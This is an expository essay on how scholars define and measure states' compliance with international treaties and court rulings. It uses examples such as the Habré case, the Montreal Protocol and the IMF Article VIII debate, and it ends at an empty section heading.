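# Defining and Measuring Compliance with International Agreements

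## Treaty obligations, rulings and compliance rates

A party complies with an international agreement when it does what a rule binding on it prescribes, whatever the reason. Political scientists and international lawyers have studied for decades why states comply and what happens when they do not, but they disagree even about how often states comply. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of the field, describes researchers who look at the same conduct and reach opposite conclusions about whether legal rules have much effect on it. Some of that disagreement is about evidence, but much of it is about what to count.

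### Treaties and the duties they create

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Accords, conventions, covenants and protocols can all be treaties. Some treaties have two parties, like an agreement on air routes, and others include nearly every state in the world. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) reports that some 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral treaties were in effect when it was written.

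A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. For most major treaties, a state consents by ratifying the text, which formally confirms to the other states that it accepts the obligations. A state that joins later usually does so by accession, which has the same effect. In most countries the legislature must approve a treaty before the government can ratify it, so a state may sign a treaty and never become a party to it. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but did not ratify it, so American emissions could not breach the Protocol and do not belong in a measure of compliance with it.

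States also have obligations under customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of consistent practice. Most research on compliance is about treaties, and Simmons notes that political scientists have scarcely studied customary rules, which are harder to define precisely.

A single treaty can contain several kinds of duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It also requires them to destroy any they already have, report what they hold and what they are doing to carry out the Convention, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which checks the declarations. Other treaties set a result and leave the means to each state. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012, and each could choose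 its own mix of taxes, regulation and permit trading.

*Various Means of Enforcement in International Law* (Iwasawa, 2023) traces reporting to the 1919 constitution of the International Labour Organization, under which member states report every year on the labour conventions they have joined. The drafters of the main United Nations human rights treaties later copied this system. Treaties on the environment, trade and arms control also use versions of it.

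Compliance with some kinds of duty is easier to count than with others. A report has a due date, and a secretariat can note whether it arrived. Inspectors can weigh a stockpile before and after destruction. A duty not to make chemical weapons, by contrast, applies every day in every laboratory in the country, and complying with it produces no event for an observer to record. Wording also matters, because "must" creates a firm obligation, while "should", even in a binding treaty, leaves a state a good deal of discretion.

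### Who decides whether a state has complied

A domestic court can summon an unwilling defendant, but no international court has that power over states in general. Legal scholars call the international order "horizontal", which *Adjudication and the International Order* explains as meaning that no authority above states can judge them and enforce rules without their agreement. Each state therefore ordinarily judges its own conduct. If another state protests, the two governments exchange legal arguments, and often nobody settles which of them was right.

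States can give up this privilege, and many have done so for particular subjects. Simmons calls the authority to be the final judge of one's own actions the most basic aspect of sovereignty, and finds it puzzling that governments willingly hand part of this authority to courts. But a court needs the state's consent. In September 2025 Mali tried to sue Algeria at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over the destruction of a Malian military drone. Mali had no existing Algerian consent to rely on, so it used a procedure that invites the other state to agree. The Court forwarded the application to Algeria but, as the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025) reports, did not enter it on its list of cases. The Court cannot decide whether Algeria broke any rule unless Algeria agrees.

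A state can consent to the ICJ in three ways:

- It can join the other side in referring a dispute to the Court after the dispute has arisen.
- It can become a party to a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) puts the number of treaties that give the Court such jurisdiction at more than 300.
- It can file a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance, towards any other state that has done the same. Iceland became the seventy-fifth state to do this in February 2026, according to Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*. That is fewer than two in five of the 193 UN members.

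*Compromissory Clauses and the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* points out that few disputes reach the Court with the current agreement of everyone involved. When the respondent is unwilling, the applicant has to rely on consent that the respondent gave earlier. States also attach exceptions to their declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction. A Canadian declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, excluded disputes over certain fisheries measures in the northwest Atlantic and reserved Canada's right to add exceptions at any time, with immediate effect.

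The ICJ, in The Hague, is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. Its fifteen judges decide disputes between states and give advisory opinions on legal questions from UN bodies. The Court's judgments and its provisional measures, which are interim orders issued before it decides a case, bind the states in the case, but its advisory opinions are not binding.

Panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hear complaints by one member that another has broken the trade agreements, and their reports bind the state concerned once the membership has adopted them. Regional human rights courts, such as the European Court of Human Rights and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, give binding judgments on whether a state has violated a person's rights. Most of the European court's work comes from individuals, who sent it more than 65,000 applications in 2013, according to Iwasawa. Investment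 tribunals also issue binding awards. They are panels of arbitrators, normally appointed for one case, that hear foreign investors' claims for compensation from the states where they invested.

A UN treaty committee consists of independent experts who supervise a human rights treaty. The Human Rights Committee, for example, supervises the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A committee reviews states' reports and, where the state has accepted the procedure, considers complaints from individuals. It can find a violation and recommend a remedy or a change in the law, but its findings are not legally binding. "Ruling" is a convenient word for any of these decisions, provided it is clear in each case whether the decision is binding.

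Many environmental treaties have an even softer procedure. Under the Montreal Protocol, which controls substances that damage the ozone layer, a committee made up mostly of state representatives looks into doubts about a party's performance. A party can also refer itself to the committee. The usual response is advice, technical help or money, on the view that states often fall short because they lack the means to comply.

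"Binding" means only that the state has a legal duty to carry out the decision. Radio Algérie's *Guterres Emphasizes the Mandatory Respect for the Rulings of the International Court* (2026) reports that in April 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called respect for the ICJ's rulings mandatory under the UN Charter. However, there is no officer to enforce them, as a bailiff would in a national system. An injured state may take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally breach its own obligations but are lawful in response to another state's wrong if they are proportionate and do not involve force. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but only where it finds a threat to peace, a breach of it or an act of aggression. Otherwise, carrying out a ruling depends largely on the state that lost.

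### First-order and second-order compliance

Researchers still distinguish two kinds of compliance using terms from Roger Fisher's *Improving compliance with international law* (1981). First-order compliance is a state's compliance with standing rules, such as those in a treaty. Second-order compliance is its compliance with a third party's authoritative decision about those rules in a particular case.

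The case of Hissène Habré involves both. Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, then fled to Senegal. Senegal was a party to the UN Convention against Torture, which requires a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory to either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Victims filed complaints in Senegal in 2000. Years passed without a trial, and Senegal did not extradite Habré when Belgium asked for him. This was a failure of first-order compliance, but at this stage it was only an accusation, which Senegal did not accept.

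Belgium sued Senegal at the ICJ in 2009. Both states were parties to the Convention against Torture, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes about it. In July 2012 the Court held that Senegal had breached the Convention and must submit Hissène Habré's case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. The ruling gave Senegal a second obligation, much narrower than the first and specific to Senegal. A month later, Senegal agreed with the African Union to create a special court in Dakar. That court began to try Habré in 2015 and sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2016.

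Senegal's second-order compliance was good, though slow. Its first-order record still includes more than a decade of breach, which its actions after 2012 do not erase. A researcher could accurately count the case as a success or a failure, depending on whether they measured Senegal's response to the judgment or its conduct beforehand. Had Senegal prosecuted Habré promptly in 2000, there would have been no lawsuit or ruling, and its compliance would not have appeared in any court's statistics.

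Fisher's second category, second-order compliance, covers more than binding judgments. Simmons illustrates it with a WTO panel, the ICJ and the UN Human Rights Committee, although the Committee's findings are not binding. A study that combines these bodies therefore counts recommendations together with legal duties, and a low compliance rate may mean only that the sample included many recommendations.

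Researchers have since applied the distinction to particular institutions and found gaps in the research on both kinds of compliance. Wright-Smith, in *The decision to comply*, a study of the Inter-American Court's decisions between 1989 and 2008, argues that scholars had given much less attention to compliance with court decisions than to compliance with treaty provisions. Elsig (2015), in *WTO dispute settlement and the study of compliance*, found very little systematic research on compliance with WTO law, despite a common belief that the WTO's dispute system had worked well for twenty years.

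### Numerators, denominators and base rates

A compliance rate is the number of times someone kept a rule divided by the number of times they could have kept or broken it.

Suppose a public library lends 1,000 books in a month and borrowers return 930 of them on time. Measured by loans, the compliance rate is 930 out of 1,000, or 93 percent. If 400 people borrowed those books and ten of them were responsible for all 70 late returns, the rate measured by borrowers is 390 out of 400, or 97.5 percent. Both rates describe the same behaviour, but one counts loans and the other counts people who returned every book on time.

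Now suppose the library also has a rule against talking in the reading room. The librarian can record each time somebody talks, but not each time somebody might have talked and kept quiet, because there is no clear point where one such occasion ends and the next begins. She can count breaches, but she has no denominator with which to calculate a rate. Many treaty rules are more like the rule on talking than the rule on loans, and some scholars conclude that first-order compliance in general has no rate. Rulings are more like loans, since each one names a state and usually specifies what it has to do.

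A base rate is the general frequency of something, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If 93 percent of a library's loans come back on time, the librarian starts by estimating a 93 percent chance that a stranger will return a book on time. If she then learns that he owes three books to the library in the next town, she lowers the estimate.

Simmons describes the difficulty of negotiating a treaty as one of credible commitment: states miss out on gains they could make together because neither knows whether the other will keep its promises. Each has reasons to misrepresent its intentions. Even an honest government's interests may later shift, making it attractive to break the agreement.

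A base rate of compliance would help a government decide whether to sign a treaty. Suppose the government gains *b* if its partner complies, and loses *c* if the partner cheats while the government complies. If the partner complies with probability *p*, signing is worthwhile on average when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss would be four times the gain, the partner has to be more than 80 percent likely to comply. If the loss would be nineteen times the gain, as it might in an agreement to give up a weapon, the threshold is 95 percent. The belief that states usually keep their promises might be enough for the first treaty, but for the second the negotiator would need to know whether "usually" means 90 percent of the time or 99 percent.

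Like the librarian, the negotiator would look beyond the base rate, at the partner's record and what it was prepared to give up to join. Simmons discusses the argument that a hard ratification process is informative because a government that did not mean to comply would be unlikely to take on the political difficulty of getting the treaty through its legislature. The negotiator's estimate also affects what she asks for in the text. If she thinks a breach is fairly likely, then inspections, a clause giving a court jurisdiction or an easy right of withdrawal may be worth a concession elsewhere. If she thinks it very unlikely, she may prefer to use her bargaining power on something else.

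## Compliance, implementation, effectiveness and influence

A negotiator who wants to know how likely her partner is to comply will find a lot of research that instead measures implementation, effectiveness or influence. Implementation is whether governments passed the laws a treaty called for, effectiveness is whether the problem got smaller, and influence is whether the treaty changed anybody's conduct. A state can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

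### The four definitions

Most political scientists start from Oran Young, who wrote in 1979 that compliance occurs when "the actual behavior of a given subject conforms to prescribed behavior". Young says violation occurs when behaviour "departs significantly" from what the rule prescribes, which leaves some room for trivial lapses. Simmons adopts this definition in her 1998 review. Kal Raustiala and Anne-Marie Slaughter, in a 2002 survey of the field, likewise treat compliance as conformity between an actor's behaviour and a specified rule. Neither definition mentions motive, so a state that has never had a nuclear weapon complies with a nuclear test ban as fully as one that has closed its test site.

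Implementation means the domestic laws, budgets and agencies that a state sets up to carry out an agreement. Simmons treats these as aids to compliance, not as compliance itself. Harold Jacobson and Edith Brown Weiss, who led a comparison of nine countries under five environmental accords, also ask whether a country follows the measures it has adopted when they assess compliance. Implementation and compliance overlap where a treaty requires legislation. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make the prohibited acts crimes under its own law, so a party with no such law is in breach even if nobody in the country has ever made a chemical weapon.

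Effectiveness is how much an agreement reduces the problem it was made to solve. Influence is the difference between how a state behaves and how it would have behaved without the agreement. Usage varies, however, and Raustiala and Slaughter count some changes in behaviour as effectiveness.

An emissions treaty can illustrate the differences between compliance, influence and effectiveness. Let *L* be the limit for one country, *E* its emissions, and *N* what it would have emitted without the treaty. The country complies if *E* is no greater than *L*, and the treaty's influence on it is *N* − *E*. If *L* is 100 and both *N* and *E* are 95, the country complies but the treaty has had no influence. If *L* is 100, *N* is 150 and *E* is 110, the country is in breach, although the treaty has cut its emissions by 40. Assessing effectiveness also requires measuring pollution in the air. Nobody can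 observe *N*, so influence is much harder to establish than compliance.

### Cases in which they separate

A state can comply without implementing anything. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union made an interim agreement in 1972 to freeze their launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that the United States had no such launchers under construction, so it could comply with this part of the agreement by carrying on as before. Similarly, the Kyoto Protocol allowed Russia to keep its emissions at their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them far below that level.

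Implementing an agreement does not guarantee compliance with it. In 2007 Senegal belatedly implemented part of the Convention against Torture by amending its criminal law so that its courts could try torture committed abroad. It was still in breach when the International Court of Justice gave judgment five years later, because it had not put Hissène Habré on trial. The European Union had a law against drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres, but Downs and colleagues report that fishing crews in the Mediterranean widely ignored it.

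The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement among coastal states on marine pollution, illustrates compliance without effectiveness. Its negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, so governments had little to breach, and pollution increased. Downs and colleagues blame the lack of enforcement, but better enforcement could not have achieved much when the agreement contained so few restrictions.

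A state can also miss its target and still reduce the problem. The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the start of 1996. Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it would miss this deadline, and kept producing until 2000, when it closed its remaining production with foreign funding. Strictly, Russia was in breach for years, but its output was falling, partly because of the donors' programme and partly because of the state of its economy.

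The same treaty is a disputed case of compliance without influence. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, cited by Downs and colleagues, concluded that the original Protocol codified cuts that polluting countries were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts did come before ratification, but firms and governments may act early because they expect a treaty, and cuts made for that reason are part of its influence.

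Public health researchers face the same difficulty. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* distinguishes the finding that many tobacco control policies work from the question of whether adopting a treaty was an effective way to reduce smoking. A government can raise cigarette taxes without joining a convention, and if it would have raised them anyway, the convention did not cause any resulting drop in smoking.

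### Whether treaties have had their intended effects

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve. They searched eleven databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the impact of a treaty among more than two countries. Their statistical analysis used the 82 higher-quality studies, which supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

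The studies had measured very different things, such as child labour and trade flows, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each to a z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty). But a z-statistic depends on the sample size as well as the size of the effect. If two studies each find that a treaty cut child labour by two percentage points, and one has four times as many observations, its standard error will be about half as large and its z-statistic about twice as large. Pooled z-statistics are therefore better evidence that an effect exists than of how big it is.

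Hoffman and colleagues found consistent intended effects in only one policy area, trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that among the studies of social outcomes and civil liberties, two of the largest intended effects were for a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful associations of any treaty, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that they will face few consequences for violating them.

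The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with greater effectiveness, while mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Effects appeared largest when researchers measured them from the signing of a treaty, much smaller from ratification and absent from entry into force, according to Hoffman's summary, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders. He takes this to mean that treaties work more by socialising governments during the negotiations than by binding them afterwards. The pattern would fit equally well if governments that had just decided to reform signed the treaty and started the reform at about the same time.

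Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough to tell, and "no measurable effect" covers both cases. The 53 treaties are less than 2% of the roughly 3,000 multilateral treaties in John Gamble's count, which Simmons cites, and there is no reason to think that researchers picked them at random. The result on enforcement is also open to doubt, because governments write the treaties. Simmons raises this problem with strong peace agreements, which governments probably design when they are already especially keen to settle, so that keenness may explain the peace.

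Even with perfect data, the study could not give the negotiator her base rate, because it measures effects rather than compliance. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists economic growth, health status and trade flows among the outcomes, but slow growth is not in itself a breach of a treaty. Simmons observes in her 2010 review that a government could keep every promise it made under a trade agreement and see little change in trade if the agreement required very little.

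Some human rights outcomes are closer to what the treaty rule covers, such as the amount of torture under a treaty that forbids it. But an impact study still estimates a difference between two groups or two periods. If parties to a treaty follow its rule 95 percent of the time, and similar states outside the treaty act the same way equally often, the estimated effect is zero even though the parties' compliance rate is 95 percent.

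Benjamin Valentino and his co-authors used data on 148 international conflicts since 1900 to test whether states that had ratified the relevant Hague or Geneva treaty on the laws of war intentionally killed fewer civilians, and found no difference. Simmons thinks the treaties might have had an indirect influence that this test would miss, for instance by making governments less willing to choose a strategy of siege and starvation. Both the finding and her objection concern the treaties' influence rather than how often armies kept the rules.

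### The argument that high compliance reflects shallow commitments

Even a well-measured compliance rate may be a poor guide to how the next treaty will work. Downs and colleagues argued this in 1996 against what they called the managerial school, which included Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Ronald Mitchell and Young. Managerial scholars held that states generally comply, even with little enforcement, and that most failures come from ambiguous texts, weak administration or social and economic upheaval. They concluded that better enforcement was not the way to increase cooperation. Downs and colleagues largely accepted this account of how states behave but disputed the conclusion about enforcement.

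Their argument begins with the fact that states choose which treaties to make. States could write many different agreements on tariffs or missiles, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to keep breaking. Any sample of treaties is therefore skewed toward those that are easy to keep. Simmons gives an example from Young's own work. Young explains why states complied with the partial ban on nuclear tests, which had no enforcement, but concedes that they had only very weak incentives to violate it.

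Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with hardly any rehearsal time make as few mistakes as the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because she overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestras were playing easier pieces.

The difficulty of the music corresponds to the *depth of cooperation*, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In the emissions example, this is *N* − *L*. Since *N* is unobservable, Downs and colleagues propose estimating it from the position at the time of signing or from the trend before signing. They concede that both methods are crude.

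An agreement's depth is connected to its enforcement. In some agreements, nobody gains by deviating, as with a rule about which side of the road to drive on. In others, each party benefits if all show restraint, but benefits more if it cheats while the rest comply. Tariff agreements can be like this. A government benefits when its partners open their markets, but it also has voters who want protection.

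Suppose a government gains *g* by cheating for one period, after which its partner withdraws cooperation for *n* periods, each of which costs the government *m*. If it values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *m*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ⁿ).

Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95 in their model. At that value, two periods of punishment outweigh a gain of up to about 1.85*m*, and endless punishment outweighs a gain of up to 19*m*. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, where both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions about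 what governments want, but the relationship between the size of the cut and the length of the punishment does not depend on those numbers. The punishment also need not match the injury to the other side, as long as the cheating country loses at least as much as it would gain by cheating.

High compliance with little enforcement may mean that states will keep their promises without enforcement, or that they have avoided making the kinds of promises that would require it. Researchers cannot tell which from compliance data alone.

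To choose between the two, Downs and colleagues look at how deep actual treaties have been. The second SALT agreement would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent, and its limits very closely matched what both sides planned to build. In trade, commitments did become deeper over time, and enforcement became stronger too. Under the old GATT system, a losing state could block a panel's report, and members authorised retaliation only once. The WTO, created after the much more demanding Uruguay Round of negotiations, made adopting reports and authorising retaliation almost automatic.

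They examine violations to see whether the managerial school's innocent explanations hold up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which they treat as the most ambitious arms control agreement, also had the most compliance problems. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, as did an Italian cruiser. A lack of administrative capacity does not explain these oversized cruisers. They also cite the battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 percent heavier than announced, but Japan had left the treaty by the time it laid the ship down. Under the GATT, governments regularly broke rules they understood in order to please domestic interest groups.

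The evidence on depth is weaker than the evidence on deliberate violation. Downs and colleagues admit that three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions. One removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe, another reduced conventional forces there, and a third cut strategic nuclear arsenals. They largely set these treaties aside because the cuts are measured against a Soviet political system that no longer existed. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. If a deep treaty without enforcement can always be attributed to a change in what the parties wanted, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

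### The managerial reply

Managerial scholars already accepted that states sign what suits them. Chayes and Chayes had argued that a government has little reason to agree to a text that does not serve its interests, but also that negotiations help to form those interests. Ministries that had never considered the problem have to take a position on it and learn what other governments know, and the government may end up wanting something it did not want at the start. If that is right, measuring a treaty's depth from the government's position at signing leaves out whatever the treaty had already achieved by then.

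Treaties can also become deeper after states join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The Protocol's history is a good case for the managerial school, though not a pure one, because the treaty also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined.

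The managerial school objects to enforcement on practical grounds. Retaliation hurts the state that carries it out, often fails to affect the violator and may provoke further retaliation. Only major powers can impose sanctions alone, usually on weaker countries, so other states doubt that the sanctions are legitimate. Threats also cannot make a ministry monitor emissions if it has neither the staff nor the instruments, so help may do more for a government that cannot comply. Jacobson and Brown Weiss found that administrative capacity, which includes trained staff, money, legal authority and access to information, was crucial across the nine countries they studied.

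Both schools cite the rules on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, which reduced the oily water they had to discharge. Mitchell found that compliance became almost perfect even though the equipment was expensive. He credited transparency, because inspectors could check for the tanks in port instead of having to monitor discharges across an ocean. Downs and colleagues reply that states could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000 a day. Since monitoring became easier and penalties became harsher at the same time, this case cannot show which change mattered more.

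Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement was the only design feature associated with success and that transparency was not, which gives some support to Downs's position. But Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have led to more cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They object that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand.

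A useful test would be a treaty that became harder to keep after states had joined, since they could not have chosen it for being easy to keep. Judith Kelley's study of the International Criminal Court, which Simmons describes, comes close. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other governments to promise not to surrender Americans to the Court, sometimes by threatening to cut their military aid. Such a promise conflicted with a member's duty to cooperate with the Court. Kelley found that members with a strong commitment to the rule of law tended to refuse. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, citing their existing obligations, while Botswana gave in. Some states will keep a promise even when doing so hurts them, but a negotiator would have to know which states these are.

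The argument about depth limits which treaties that negotiator can apply the compliance figures to, but it does not make the figures wrong. If nearly all the treaties behind a base rate of 95 percent required little, the figure is a reasonable starting point for another undemanding treaty, but probably too high for one that requires a party to give up something it badly wants.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

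The problem of depth, which concerns the treaties states write, has a parallel in the question of which states join them. Researchers have debated this question in most detail over the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement forbids members to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, or to use different exchange rates for different kinds of transaction, unless the Fund approves. A new member can keep its existing restrictions under a transitional clause with no deadline, and accepts the Article VIII obligations in a separate step when it chooses.

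This arrangement is useful for research because some members of the same organisation have made the commitment and others have not. In a 2000 article, Beth Simmons compared IMF members' policies using yearly data from the 1960s to the 1990s, controlling for economic and political differences. She found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments. They were also more likely to comply when other countries in their region did. She argued that governments comply to protect their reputations, because breaking a public legal commitment risks alarming investors, who can punish a government more quickly than the Fund can.

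Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the treaty might be screening its members rather than constraining them. In an invented example, 50 liberal governments restrict payments in 10 percent of years and 50 protectionist ones in 60 percent, whether or not they have accepted the treaty's obligation. If 45 of the liberal governments and five of the protectionist ones accept it, those that accept will restrict payments in 15 percent of years and the rest in 55 percent, a 40-point gap that the treaty did not cause.

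A researcher who could see which governments were liberal would compare like with like, and the gap would disappear. Controls for growth, reserves or openness to trade do part of this work. Von Stein's concern was with what the controls leave out, such as a finance minister's private conviction that payments should be free. Her model therefore has two linked equations:

- acceptance of Article VIII depends on observed conditions and an unobserved part, *u*;
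- restriction of payments depends on observed conditions, on whether the state has accepted Article VIII, and on an unobserved part, *e*.

If *u* and *e* are correlated, the same hidden factors drive both decisions, and an ordinary comparison counts their effect as the treaty's. Von Stein estimated the equations together to allow for this correlation. She found considerable evidence of hidden factors, and concluded that the legal commitment did little to constrain states apart from the conditions that led them to make it.

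Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. They accepted that selection was a serious problem but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain. It can attract governments already inclined to comply and then hold them to their commitments when their circumstances change, so evidence of screening is not evidence against constraint. They also objected that von Stein's results depended on strong assumptions about how unobserved factors are distributed, which nobody can check directly.

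Their own method was matching. They paired each case of a government that had accepted Article VIII with the most similar case of one that had not, discarded cases with no good counterpart, and compared the policies of the rest. They still found that Article VIII had an effect. Matching needs fewer assumptions about statistical distributions, but it can only match on what researchers have measured. If the minister's private conviction was what mattered, two countries could look identical in the data even though their ministers held different convictions.

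Each side's method is weakest where the other's is strongest, and the exchange did not settle how much Article VIII constrains governments. Simmons's 2010 review cites both papers and calls the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect". The raw figures also measure compliance only approximately, because a restriction on payments is not a breach if the IMF has approved it.

How much the dispute matters depends on what the negotiator wants to predict. A base rate drawn from states that joined voluntarily is least reliable for a treaty that must also include unwilling states. In the invented example, states that accept the obligation comply in 85 percent of years. The negotiator can use that figure for a similar state that joins voluntarily, even though the treaty does not change states' behavior. If diplomatic pressure then brings in all the remaining states, compliance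 among all members falls to 65 percent. If the treaty had constrained its members, the newcomers would have complied more after joining.

### Whether matching conduct to a rule is too narrow

In *Beyond Compliance* (2010), Howse and Teitel argue that compliance researchers wrongly assume everyone agrees on what a rule means, and then check whether states obey it. In practice, they say, much of what happens to a legal rule depends on interpretation. Courts, officials and other states decide what the rule requires as they apply it, often taking into account other treaties on related subjects.

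Howse and Teitel also list effects of international law that no measure of compliance would capture. States may negotiate a settlement that departs from a rule but is still shaped by it. Banks may use a treaty standard to decide whom to lend to, and manufacturers may use one to design ships, even where governments have not implemented it. A treaty can also shift decisions from diplomats and generals to judges and lawyers, or change what people think a problem is about. Howse and Teitel argue that in the Balkans, prosecuting war crimes came to stand for the whole task of rebuilding after the conflict, to the detriment of local truth commissions and democratic institutions. Measuring whether states handed over suspects would not have detected that harm.

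Benedict Kingsbury had made a more basic objection in 1998. According to Howse and Teitel, he argued that nobody can build a theory of international law on compliance, because the meaning of compliance depends on a prior theory of law. For example, one state might exceed a fishing quota, admit it and offer compensation, while another exceeds the same quota and denies that the rule binds it. Someone who thinks of law as a set of commands will record two identical breaches, while someone who thinks of it as a practice of giving and accepting reasons will see that the first state upholds the rule and the second rejects it. John Ruggie, whom Howse and Teitel quote, held that these exchanges of justification may reveal more about the strength of an international regime than overt behaviour does.

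These are good reasons not to treat a compliance rate as a measure of how much international law matters, but they are less persuasive as reasons to give up the narrow definition. Most of the effects on Howse and Teitel's list are forms of influence, and researchers can study them as influence without broadening the definition of compliance. Including motive or impact in the definition would also make it impossible to ask whether the treaty caused the conduct, because the definition would already assume the answer.

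Howse and Teitel themselves accept that a focus on compliance makes sense where the parties' promises depend on each other, as in disarmament and, to a large extent, trade. A state that destroys its missiles while its rival secretly builds more is harmed however sincerely the rival justifies itself, so it needs to know whether the rival's conduct matches the rule. Kingsbury's point still applies in one respect, because measuring compliance requires someone to interpret the rule. Anyone who reports a compliance rate should therefore say whose interpretation it uses.

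## First-order compliance and the missing denominator

Two observers can agree on what a treaty requires and on every breach of it, yet disagree about how well states have complied with it, because thirty breaches may be many or few depending on how many were possible. In her 1998 review, Simmons wrote that it is "far from clear" what the denominator of a first-order compliance rate would be. She blamed the lack of a clear denominator for the opposite conclusions researchers draw from the same conduct.

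### Henkin's sentence and the realist denial

The best-known statement about how often states comply comes from the American international lawyer Louis Henkin. In *How Nations Behave*, first published in 1968, he wrote that "almost all nations observe almost all principles of international law" and "almost all of ...". Meyer (2014) notes in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* that discussions of whether international law is effective usually begin with this remark. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato wrote that if any one sentence about international law has stood the test of time, it is Henkin's.

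Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, note that people often repeat the sentence but that, as far as they know, nobody has given empirical evidence for it. The sentence is also vague about how high overall compliance is. Suppose "almost all" means 95 percent and every state has the same number of obligations. If 95 percent of states observe 95 percent of their obligations 95 percent of the time, overall compliance could be as low as 86 percent (0.95³ ≈ 0.86). If "almost all" means 90 percent, it could be as low as 73 percent.

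Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and interest, doubt that treaties restrain states much, but they do not always dispute Henkin's description. Simmons quotes Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential realists, who admitted that in most instances over four centuries states had "scrupulously observed" international law. He thought they did so because their interests happened to coincide or because the distribution of power left them little choice. Raymond Aron, a French realist, argued that nobody should judge international law by peaceful periods and secondary problems. Both men could accept that states keep nearly all their obligations and still say that keeping most of them does not test whether the law restrains states.

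Chayes and Chayes conclude that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They ask how Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Over the twenty years from 1971 to 1990, there are at least four possible answers:

- Iraq respected three of these five borders, a rate of 60 percent.
- Five borders over twenty years make 100 border-years, and Iraq began an invasion in two of them, so the rate is 98 percent.
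- The war with Iran lasted from 1980 to 1988. If every calendar year of it counts as a breach, along with 1990 for Kuwait, the rate is 90 percent.
- A realist could say that Iraq only wanted something badly enough from Iran and Kuwait, and invaded both, so the rate is zero.

Everyone in this disagreement could be using the same history book.

The realist claim is no easier to prove than Henkin's. Chayes and Chayes trace it to Machiavelli, who thought a prudent ruler should break his word when keeping it would damage him. Modern realists count a state's reputation and its wish for others to keep the treaty among its interests. That makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any act of compliance can then be explained as self-interest after the fact.

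### The argument in premises

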